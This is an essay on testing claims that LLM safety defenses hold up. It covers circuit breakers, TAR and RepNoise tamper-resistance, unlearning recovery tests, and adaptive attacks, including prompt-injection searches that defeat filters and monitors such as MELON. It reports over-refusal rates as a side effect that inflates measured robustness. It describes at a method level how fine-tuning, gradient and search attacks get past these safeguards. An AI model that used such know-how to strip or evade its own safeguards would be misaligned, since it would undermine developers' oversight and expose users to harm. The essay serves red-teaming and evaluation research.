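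### Attacks with ordinary text

*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post that appeared a few days after the models were released, is more relevant to the claims about text. It describes the original attacks as searches for input that would make the model open with a stock phrase of agreement, and reports that the model was moderately vulnerable when the search aimed for a different opening. It also reports that searches guided by the model's internal activations broke the model easily, even when the prompts had to read as fluent text. An attacker needs the weights to find such a prompt, but anyone could type it.

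Readers disagreed in the comments about how much the change of opening showed. One objected that the authors had tuned the opening on a single request and tested it on the same one. One of the authors answered that it was only the fourth opening he had tried. Another reader argued that single cases are legitimate evidence against a robustness method, since it should be judged by its worst performance. The first reader replied that he wanted to know how much harder the defense makes the attacker's job. He would call it a very strong result for circuit breakers if attackers needed four times as many runs for each success.

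Both sides can be right, because they are testing different claims. One success refutes "no attack in this class works", no matter how the testers found it, as long as they stayed within the attacker's budget. "Attacks become four times as expensive" is a claim about an average, so one request can't confirm or refute it. The critic also warned that apparent jailbreaks often fail on requests that need detailed technical knowledge, so a reader who cares whether the model gave real help would want to see its answers.

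### A lower threshold for refusal

The same post reports that the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 refused 38.5% of prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, while the original refused 4%. This contradicts the accompanying claim that the model lost almost none of its usefulness, and some of the measured robustness may have come from refusing more of everything. It doesn't break the checkpoint claim, because it doesn't make any attack more successful.

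A simple example shows how large that effect can be. Suppose a language model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a cutoff. Scores for borderline harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for disguised harmful requests follow one with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. A cutoff of 1.75 refuses 4% of the harmless requests and lets 77% of the harmful ones through. Lowering the cutoff to 0.29 refuses 38.5% of the harmless requests and lets 24% of the harmful ones through. The attack success rate falls by more than two thirds, although the language model is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

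Zou and colleagues had measured refusals themselves, on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. There the rate rose only from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. Asked about the discrepancy in the comments, one of the post's authors tested several models on both collections:

| Model | Refusals on WildChat | Refusals on OR-Bench |
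|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, untreated | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3 with circuit breakers | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Claude 3 Opus refused twice as often as the circuit-breaker model on WildChat and about a quarter as often on OR-Bench. The author read the refused requests among the 200 tested from WildChat and concluded that most of the refusals had little to do with danger. For example, the Claude models declined to write about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification, and some responses were scored incorrectly. Few ordinary requests are near the boundary between harmless and harmful, so a model can move that boundary a long way without much change in its refusal rate on WildChat.

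He suspected that the treated model had begun to react to alarming words. It refused to help someone who had Covid and could barely breathe, because the request included the phrase "without breaking the law". Another commenter thought this could be only part of the explanation, since the model also correctly refused harmful requests in French and a request to put one's boss "to sleep forever", which contains no such words. A third asked whether refusing suspicious requests is a flaw. The post's author replied that a developer has to decide which requests the model should refuse and how hard it should be to get around those refusals. Refusing more requests is the easiest way to make attacks harder, so a test of robustness has to account for it. He still considered circuit breakers a major step forward.

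Some evidence suggests that the treated model does more than refuse readily. Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers on Llama-3 with the better of their two activation-monitoring classifiers, after setting the classifier's cutoff so that both refused 6.2% of the WildChat requests. Across five test settings, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against the classifier and 3.1% against circuit breakers, compared with 32.6% against the untreated model. Matching refusal rates is the right way to control for a shifted threshold, although matching them on OR-Bench would have been more sensitive.

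Best-of-N attacks provide another indication. Researchers plot the success of these attacks against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales. A defense that only shifts the line multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by a constant, whereas one that changes its slope makes further attempts less productive. John Hughes reports that circuit breaking changed the slope "a bit", unlike an earlier defense that trained a model on examples of the attack. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain by a constant increase in the number of attempts needed.

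### Recovered knowledge and retaught knowledge

Defenses meant to remove knowledge, often called unlearning methods, need an additional check. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on facts it is supposed to lack and the model then answers questions about them, it may have kept the facts or just learned them from the fine-tuning. A model that had never encountered the facts could also pass this test after the same fine-tuning.

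The distinction between recovering knowledge and reteaching it matters only for some claims. Rosati and colleagues claimed that an attacker could not train their model to be harmful within a given budget, so either recovery or reteaching within that budget would refute the claim. Refuting a claim that the knowledge is gone from the weights requires evidence of recovery. *BLADE* (2026), for example, tests relearning by fine-tuning each model on the same facts it was meant to forget. Both the new method and a strong competitor did badly, but the test can't show how much of the knowledge was left in the models before the fine-tuning.

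Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that can. They start with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the weights of a model trained on the answer, and U the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the weights after perfect unlearning would not be predictably different.

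Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so the testers estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, apply the unlearning method to all of them, and divide them at random into a training set T and a test set V. The attacker fine-tunes the model on T, and the testers then ask about V. Because the facts in V can't be inferred from those in T, correct answers about V must come from knowledge the model already had. Each run used 628 facts for training and 157 for testing, and the main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

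The recovery rate is the treated model's accuracy on V after this retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, with settings under which the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Much stronger unlearning did not reliably help. In one series, it reduced the model's accuracy on other material to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the supposedly forgotten dates.

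Guessing alone gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scores 70%, a treated model that knows nothing will therefore have a recovery rate of about 36%, not zero. A recovery rate of 88% is somewhat less extreme than it sounds, but it is still far above what guessing would produce.

The argument also requires the facts in T and V to be independent. To test this, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, which is not far above guessing, especially for the best of several settings. The retraining therefore taught the model hardly anything about V.

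Deeb and Roger then fine-tuned models on the invented birthdays before applying the unlearning methods. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate fell below 35%, roughly what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly every birthday. They suspect fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. They used only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason to be cautious about tests like the one in *BLADE*, which uses invented facts that models must first learn by fine-tuning.

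Deeb and Roger also attacked a RepNoise model supplied by its inventors. After searching extensively over learning rates and training lengths, they reached accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original model gave. RepNoise therefore failed both the test for recovery and the comparison to an untreated model.

Later work supports the same reading of many unlearning methods. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on a few samples related to the forgotten material fully restored the knowledge, while fine-tuning on unrelated samples did not. Attacks that used biology material also restored knowledge about computer security, which the model could hardly have learned from biology texts. When an attack using one subject restores knowledge of another, that is good evidence that the defense applied one general form of suppression to both.

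Researchers have also begun to build defenses against this kind of retraining, which makes fair comparison harder. A common measure is how much the attack raises accuracy. But a model that goes from 25% to 50% has a larger rise than one that goes from 45% to 55%, even though its final accuracy is lower. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by saving a checkpoint after every pass through the unlearning data, attacking each one with Deeb and Roger's method, and comparing checkpoints that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack. On the two datasets compared this way, adding the new defense consistently left less knowledge to recover.

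Testers can't divide the material into T and V when its facts are not independent or when the target is a skill such as programming. They can instead compare the treated model with one trained from scratch without the material, if training one is practical. *UNO* (2025) does this for small image generators, using 20 examples and 50 training steps. The unlearned models passed on handwritten digits, where they relearned less than the model that had never seen the forgotten class. The same methods failed on faces, where all the unlearned models relearned more, a sign that they had kept something.

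A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. Deeb and Roger point out that their attack could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that the standard retraining attacks on an image classifier recovered little, even though the model still grouped pictures of the forgotten class together internally. A new attack that used these groups recovered more.

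An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to forgetting. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), models treated with one unlearning method reproduced almost none of the target text on three topics. An automated prompt search still succeeded at rates of 0.4 and 0.8 on two topics, and scored 0 on the third. But the same search scored 0 on all three topics against the base model, which had not undergone unlearning.

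## From one broken checkpoint to the technique

A broken checkpoint is a sample of one from all the models its technique could produce, most of which nobody has trained.

### How far a small sample reaches

Let θ be the share of a technique's models that are breakable. If testers draw n of those models at random, the probability that they break all n is at most θⁿ. When they do break all n, they can reject, at the usual 95% confidence level, every θ for which θⁿ is below 0.05. This leaves

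θ ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested, all broken | Lower bound on the breakable share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |

Breaking the only checkpoint tested rules out very little about the technique. Even if only one in ten of the technique's models were breakable, there would still be a 10% chance of picking a breakable one for the first test.

The same break is stronger evidence against a more ambitious claim. If the claim were that more than 95% of models made with Ballast, an invented technique, resist attack, one random break would refute it at this confidence level. If the claim were only that most of them do, refuting it would take five breaks in a row, because four would show only that at least 47% of Ballast models can be broken.

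The bound is cautious because it assumes nothing about which values of θ are plausible. The earlier calculation, in which one break lowered Ballast from 0.30 to 0.08, assumed that a technique either works or almost always fails. For a reader who thinks many techniques lie in between, a single break is less conclusive.

Both calculations treat the broken model as a typical product of the technique, but laboratories usually train several versions and release the one that did best in their own tests. If those tests rank the versions correctly and outsiders break the best of ten, the other nine are presumably breakable too, and the bound rises from 5% to 74%. But a version can also score best because it happens to disrupt the particular attacks in the laboratory's tests, and then a discarded version may have been stronger.

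A count of published breaks probably overstates the share of weak models, because people who break a well-known model tend to publish the result, while those who fail often move on without writing about it.

Published checkpoints also tend to resemble one another. Five models trained with the same code on the same base model may all fail because of one bug. Survey statisticians adjust for such clustering by replacing the sample size n with n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between members of the cluster. If ρ = 0.5, the five models count as about 1.7, and the bound falls from 55% to 17%.

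Even a good sample can't include versions built on base models that don't exist yet. Extending the conclusion to those versions requires an argument about why the tested models failed.

### Five reruns of the authors' own attacks

In late 2024, Qi and colleagues made the best-known attempt to retest published defenses, repeating the attacks that the RepNoise and TAR papers had used on their own checkpoints. For RepNoise, they kept the released weights, original code, data, learning rates and scoring model, and changed only one thing: they shuffled the fine-tuning examples. The original code fixed the order of the examples and always chose the model's most probable next word, so every run gave the same result.

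They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, and the published scores fell within the range of the reruns. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the untreated Llama-2 model after the same attack. Rosati and colleagues had also used those learning rates, so their claim covers the attacks that broke the model.

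For TAR, Qi and colleagues reran three 1,000-step attacks from the original paper. The checkpoint's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions started near 25%, the score expected from blind guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the reruns, but the best rerun of each attack exceeded 60%, compared with about 71% for the model before TAR was applied. With 1,273 questions, scores like these vary by chance by only about 1.4 percentage points, so luck in the scoring can't explain the difference.

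An attack that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 70% chance of failing in a single published run, but only a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. An attacker can discard failed runs, so a security claim has to hold against the attacker's best run. Zhang (2025) found the same inconsistency in a separate test of TAR, reported in the MIT graduate thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The same attack succeeded from some random starting conditions and failed from others, although models with TAR resisted tampering better than models without a safeguard.

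Qi and colleagues also repeated the attacks with Hugging Face's widely used training software instead of the inventors' own programs, and the attacks succeeded more consistently against both defenses.

For RepNoise, one likely reason is that its test code had faults. The code trained the simulated attacker to predict the question and the blank filler that pads short examples, when only the harmful answer mattered. Also, 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack the defense, so the published results are weak evidence about questions that were new to the model. Faults like these reduce the support for a technique, but they aren't evidence that it fails. That evidence comes from the reruns, which tested one file for each technique.

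### The first and second TAR checkpoints

TAR helps distinguish a flawed checkpoint from a flawed technique because its inventors replaced their first checkpoint. That first version scored at chance on the WMDP questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama-3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers, accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. The model had kept more of the knowledge than the standard test detected.

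Tamirisa and colleagues then released the second version. They had found many biology documents in the "retain set", the material that teaches a TAR model what to keep, and removed them. The chat format no longer brought the knowledge back, but the second version had become much worse at answering harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and often produced nonsense.

Qi and colleagues measured this with 100 such questions. They used an older language model, GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of each answer, which is higher when the text is less predictable and usually less fluent. They also ran standard tests of other abilities, prompting the TAR models in two ways and keeping the better score. Apart from the last row, the figures are percentages:

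| Test | Untreated Llama-3 | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions, standard format | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Compliance with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

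The stray biology documents had probably helped the first version keep its ordinary biology knowledge, so removing them fixed one fault but exposed the loss of that knowledge. The loss of mathematics, by contrast, affected both versions. Both also complied with general harmful requests more often than the untreated model did, perhaps because the new training had overwritten some of the old refusal training.

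### Why the second version resisted at all

Some of the original attacks did fail on the second version in some runs. To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's error during fine-tuning and the size of the gradient, the change each step would make to the weights. In the first few steps, the gradients were very large and the error rose sharply. The researchers suspect these oversized changes damaged the model, and that it failed the test because it no longer worked properly.

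If this explanation is right, an attacker who begins with very small steps should get past the obstacle at the start. Qi and colleagues tried this with about the same amount of compute. The spike largely disappeared, the error fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack recovered most of the model's accuracy in every run.

Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a related problem while developing TAR. With an earlier training objective, the model learned to make the attacker's error explode in the first few steps, but the later steps stayed easy. They chose a different objective to obstruct all 64 steps of each simulated attack. In one of their longer tests, the attacker's error then stayed high for all 1,000 steps, which they took as a sign that the protection generalizes. If the diagnosis is right, the error could also have stayed high because the first steps had already broken the model.

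The contaminated data and the leak through the chat format were specific to the first file, because the second had neither. The successful reruns refute the checkpoint claim for the second file. The method itself may cause the loss of mathematical ability, since the loss remained after the repair, but two versions built by one team on one base model can't establish that.

The diagnosis of early instability bears most on the idea behind TAR. This kind of training rewards anything that defeats the simulated attacks, and an obstacle in the first few steps is an easy way to defeat them. If that is why the second version behaved as it did, TAR models built on other base models should show the same spike and be broken by the same gentle start. But Qi and colleagues examined only one checkpoint, and they say only that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on" this instability.

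They also tested the inventors' explanations of their methods. Rosati and colleagues had written that RepNoise works by removing harmful information. Fine-tuning the RepNoise checkpoint on 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions, which those examples could not have taught it. The TAR checkpoint likewise regained the knowledge it was meant to lose after fine-tuning on the retain set, the material it was never supposed to forget. Both inventors' own models therefore appear to still contain the information that was meant to be removed, which undermines the explanation even if another version of the technique proves hard to attack.

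### Seven techniques on three base models

A more direct way to learn about a technique is to apply it again. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) first tested defended models that other researchers had released, then reapplied seven techniques. The benchmark measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests after tampering, scoring each answer from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing it is.

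For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. It excluded any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search could choose a model that complied with every request but had become useless. Under one unrestricted attack, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

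The search covered 21 models, and each reached a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of them were released checkpoints built with different defenses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including circuit breakers and TAR. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. The 10% limit doesn't correct for this loss because it restricts only the damage done by the attack.

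Each technique contributed only one checkpoint, so the bound for each is still 5%, not the 55% that comes from five failures in five checkpoints. The combined result is better evidence about published defenses of this general kind, though all five checkpoints share a base model.

The retrained models help address the sample-size problem. Hossain and colleagues applied seven techniques to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the default settings from the original papers, and attacked all 21 resulting models in the same way. With four of the techniques, including Booster, average harmfulness scores stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on the two models with chat training. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two more techniques cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from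 between 0.38 and 0.46 to less than 0.10, and attackers still reached average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.

Three failures out of three would put a lower bound of 37% on the technique's failure rate if the three models were independent, but one team trained them all with the same implementation. The technique's inventor could also object to the default settings, which were chosen for other models or weaker attackers.

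Hossain and colleagues addressed part of this objection for Booster and for a version of TAR taken from another team's code. They designed a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples, searched for the defense settings that best resisted it, and then searched again for the best attacks on the tuned models. Under the weak attack, tuned Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tuned TAR version lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also usually reduced the damage to the model's other abilities.

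Every version of both defenses, tuned or not, ended at 0.82 or higher against the full-strength attack. This is strong evidence against any claim that Booster or TAR, as people currently train them, preserves refusals when the attacker can fine-tune at will. It doesn't rule out that other settings would work, because the researchers tuned the defenses only against the weak attack.

The weak attack is also much closer to what some of these defenses were built for. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model on its own servers can limit the number of steps and screen the data, and for that company Booster's 0.07 on Qwen might be worth having. Neither restriction applies to someone who has downloaded the weights.

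Tamirisa and colleagues mainly claimed that TAR restricts dangerous knowledge, but the benchmark measures refusal. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that their refusal model reduced the average attack success rate after tampering only from 72.5% to 63.9%. The small effect that Hossain and colleagues found is therefore roughly what readers could have expected, and the claim about knowledge remains largely untested on new base models.

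The same study also attacked a few larger models. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. A second attack brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88 and Qwen3-8B to 0.89. None of these models had a special defense, so the runs show that ordinary refusal training is still fragile at the larger sizes, but they don't test any defense technique or establish what would happen with frontier models.

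### Refuting a technique through its mechanism

Repeating a technique on more models is expensive, and the sample will always be small. The alternative is to find the assumption the technique depends on and show that an attacker can violate it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six defenses this way. These defenses are programs that check or alter a prompt before the model answers, rather than trained checkpoints, but the same method of argument applies to both.

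For each defense, the auditors wrote down the condition it relies on and asked whether a jailbreak written in ordinary, fluent language could satisfy that condition. Before looking at the data, they fixed their predictions of what pattern the results would show if the condition failed. The tests used 100 publicly circulating jailbreaks and six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

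A defense called Erase-and-Check is the clearest case. It deletes progressively longer pieces from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains each time. Its inventors proved that if an attacker appends a short string to a harmful request, the defense detects the request at least as reliably as the filter would without the string, because one of the deletions removes exactly that string. A jailbreak written as a story has no such string to remove. Pratap and colleagues therefore predicted that the filter would classify all shortened versions of a given prompt the same way, as safe or unsafe, no matter how much text was deleted.

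Both predictions held. Jailbreaks succeeded 13.2% of the time whether the defense deleted up to a tenth of the prompt or up to half of it, compared with 13.3% with no defense. None of the 1,800 records contained both safe and unsafe verdicts for the same prompt. The argument also applies to versions of Erase-and-Check that nobody has built, because any version that only deletes text from the end relies on the same condition.

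However, a bug that prevented the deletions would also produce a flat line, so the audit would be stronger with a control in which the same code detected an appended string.

Another defense in the audit flags prompts whose wording is statistically unusual. It flagged none of 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks. Its inventors had already said it would miss human-written prompts, so Pratap and colleagues classify this as a failure of deployment rather than design. The theorem behind Erase-and-Check also remains true. In both cases the audit refutes a belief about the technique's scope, namely that it protects against fluent jailbreaks.

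Predictions of this kind are useful only if some result could contradict them. For a defense that masks parts of a prompt and has the model fill them in again, Pratap and colleagues predicted that the outcome would follow the model's tendency to refuse, with some added noise. Attack success then fell from 56% to 28% on one model and rose from 24% to 36% on another. The auditors count this as confirmation, but noise is a poor explanation for a halving with a p-value below 0.001, and a prediction that fits both a large improvement and a deterioration rules out little.

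Auditors can also introduce faults. The published description of one defense, which monitors whole conversations, didn't specify how to combine evidence from successive messages. Pratap and colleagues supplied a standard statistical rule, and the monitor then caught only 12.1% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks. The low rate may be due to the idea behind the defense or to the rule they chose.

### What it takes to refute a technique

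These cases suggest two ways to refute a claim about a technique. One is to use attacks within the claimed limits to break several versions, trained by different people on different base models with settings the inventors accept. The treated models should also do hardly better than untreated ones. If they do noticeably better, the technique has some effect, and the testers have refuted only a claim about how large that effect is.

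The other relies on mechanism. Testers identify what the protection depends on, show that a permitted attacker can avoid it, and confirm a prediction that a careless training run would not explain. This can work with very few models if the dependence comes from the technique itself, as it does when a weakness follows from Erase-and-Check's basic operation. A weakness that happened to develop during one training run doesn't show that the technique is flawed, even if it fully explains why that model failed.

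By these standards, the claim that TAR preserves refusals under determined fine-tuning is close to refuted, and TAR's inventors never had strong evidence for it. The claim that TAR restricts dangerous knowledge is less settled. Outsiders have shown that both released biosecurity checkpoints were defective, but one team built both on the same base model. A plausible mechanism, that the attacker's gradients explode at the start of fine-tuning, has been confirmed on the second checkpoint. Someone could now train TAR on two or three other models and check whether the same thing happens. If it does, and a gentle start defeats each model, there would be little reason to think the technique works in its present form. If it doesn't, the diagnosis applies only to the second checkpoint, and the inventors' case improves.

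### When a repair rescues a technique

Inventors of a broken defense often reply that an improved version might hold. Qi and colleagues accept that this is possible for both RepNoise and TAR. In the earlier version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR did not withstand fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. They similarly thought future work could easily fix this, since they had already shown they could patch a particular weakness.

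The reply is reasonable, since people have rescued many sound ideas from bad first versions. But anyone can give it after any failure, so it can't count in a technique's favor until someone builds the improved version and outsiders attack it.

The second TAR checkpoint shows how a repair can test an explanation for a failure. After the first version leaked its knowledge, a defender could blame the contaminated data. Tamirisa and colleagues removed the contamination and the leak stopped, which is good evidence that they had found its cause. But reruns of their own fine-tuning attacks still broke the cleaned version, so contaminated data can't explain its vulnerability to fine-tuning.

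A repair should also preserve the model's usefulness. As Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a team can make any model resist attack by replacing its weights with random numbers. The second TAR checkpoint is far from that extreme, but its garbled biology answers show that part of the improvement came from losing harmless knowledge. A defender who claims the repair worked should compare the two versions at the same level of usefulness.

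The TAR paper included some of its attacks because they had broken intermediate versions of the method. That is good engineering, but it also means the released model had already been repaired several times. Its success against those attacks shows that the repairs worked, and gives much less reason to expect that it will withstand the next attack. Better evidence would come from testing the repaired model against attacks that played no part in the repairs.

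Sometimes the claim changes, with or without a change to the model. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues tested claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The claim later shrank to hundreds of steps, with 500 as the example. The successful reruns lasted 1,000 steps, so they refute the older claim. To use them against the newer one, a critic would have to know how much of the model's accuracy had returned by step 500.

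The narrower claim may well be true, and a defense that takes an attacker several hundred steps to break could have some value. But we can't assume it is as important as the claim it replaced. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result to hold up in second-party tests was several hundred. Readers can reasonably expect a new paper's claim to shrink similarly.

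If outsiders also break a repaired Ballast model, that is further evidence against the technique. Applying the updating rule for a break a second time lowers the probability that Ballast is sound from 0.08 to 0.02, provided that faults in the two versions are independent. The probability would fall less if both versions shared an undiscovered bug, and a defender who suspects one can look for it. The defender should also state what the repaired model is supposed to withstand before the next round of attacks, because limits chosen afterward can exclude whichever attack succeeded.

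## Attacks built for one defense

The checkpoint claim covers every attack the threat model permits. Unless the threat model assumes the defense stays secret, this includes attacks by people who have read the paper, run the code and looked for what the authors missed. Secrecy is an unrealistic assumption for a released checkpoint, because the weights and usually the training method are public.

An attack that ignores how the defense works is a much weaker test. For example, ordinary fine-tuning sometimes failed to break TAR's second checkpoint, while fine-tuning with the gentle start that Qi and colleagues designed for that checkpoint succeeded every time.

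According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), an adaptive attack must begin after the designers have completely specified the defense, use knowledge of that defense, and obey only the limits in the threat model. If the designers then change the defense, the attacker has to take the change into account. A final adaptive attack is therefore similar to the test data that researchers set aside until they have finished training a model.

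### Lessons from image classifiers

The practice comes from research on programs that label images. An attacker can make a program mislabel an image by changing its pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to increase the program's error.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference. The inventors claimed, without a mathematical proof, that these defenses resisted attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to attackers. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially, within the limits each defense's paper had set.

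One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, turns the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually alters none of them, so the gradient is useless to an attacker. An attack by the defense's inventors left the model with 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit on pixel changes.

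The inventors had also trained a version of the model on attacked images and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, lower than the accuracy of a model trained on attacked images without the encoding. In the original results, images made to fool a different model had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger direct attack left it at 80%. Attackers with more access should not do worse, so the direct attack was probably not working properly.

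The claims for two of the nine defenses held up. Both trained the model on attacked images, and the better one kept 47% accuracy. Adaptive attacks therefore don't break every claim, which makes their successes more informative.

By 2020, nearly all papers proposing new defenses included adaptive tests, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless circumvented all 13 defenses it examined. Many researchers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without redesigning it for their own.

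One defense used a separate detector for each type of image. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool all the detectors at once, but an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the label that the program chooses. The mistake was subtle, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defense to hold because its designers seemed to have done everything right. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked one detector at a time and reduced the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11%.

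They concluded that no single attack would have worked against all 13 defenses and that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand. They left open the possibility that some versions of the defensive techniques might still make a model more robust. An author's statement that a defense survived an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence until readers know how well the attack suited the defense.

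### Twelve defenses for language models

Much language-model research has gone back to testing defenses against fixed sets of known jailbreaks, or against general-purpose attacks run on small budgets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider this worse than what image researchers did a decade earlier. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email.

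Only three of the 12 defenses are trained into the model itself, as a released checkpoint's defense is. One of the three is circuit breakers, and the new attack succeeded against it on every request. The other nine add instructions to the prompt, filter the model's inputs or outputs, or set a hidden test that an injected instruction should fail.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, choosing whichever seemed most promising for each defense. The first follows gradients. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks, and the third has a language model repeatedly revise the most promising attempts. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, whereas most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The researchers checked the successful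 attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting errors in the scoring.

Their results for undefended models show how a fixed test can mislead. A standard prompt injection never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the automated search succeeded in 75% of cases. Someone who added a useless defense to this model and tested it with the standard injection would have reported perfect protection.

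The search was effective even without knowledge of the defense. MELON, one of the 12 defenses, runs the model a second time on a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action in both runs. On a Llama model, the search got past MELON in 76% of cases through persistence and feedback alone. When it was also told how MELON works, it succeeded in 95%.

How much knowing the defense helps an attacker depends on the model. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares attacks chosen with and without regard to the defense, and measures the remaining risk on material not used to choose them. Taking the defense into account raised the risk score from 0.57 to 0.87 on Gemma 3 and from 0.48 to 0.64 on Gemma 4. On Qwen 3.8 it made almost no difference, and with smaller search budgets the attacks chosen without regard to the defense did slightly better.

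Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, and say they are studying whether a defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They would give no credit to a defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day, unlike good encryption, which no existing computer can break. This assumption works for testing a claim that no attack succeeds, but not a claim that a defense makes attacks require more computing power.

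Their data nevertheless include some evidence about cost. The search could send up to 800 queries in each case:

| Model and defense | Search success rate | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defense | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defense | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 47% | 73.5 |
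| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 49% | 82 |

Spotlighting, which marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it, had no measurable effect on Gemini but seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, though they didn't test this. PIGuard, a filter, more than tripled the median number of queries in a successful search against Gemini, to 46, and the true increase is larger because the medians leave out failed searches. But 46 queries is still a trivial number, and with PIGuard Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

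### What a tuned attack can prove

A defender might object that an attack tuned to one model proves little about the defense, because clever people with enough time can find a weakness in any particular model. Whether this objection is right depends on what we are asking: whether a working attack exists, how much effort it takes to find, or whether it also works on another model trained the same way.

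An attack tuned to one checkpoint still refutes the claim about that checkpoint, even if it fails on all other weights, and it works for everyone who downloads those weights.

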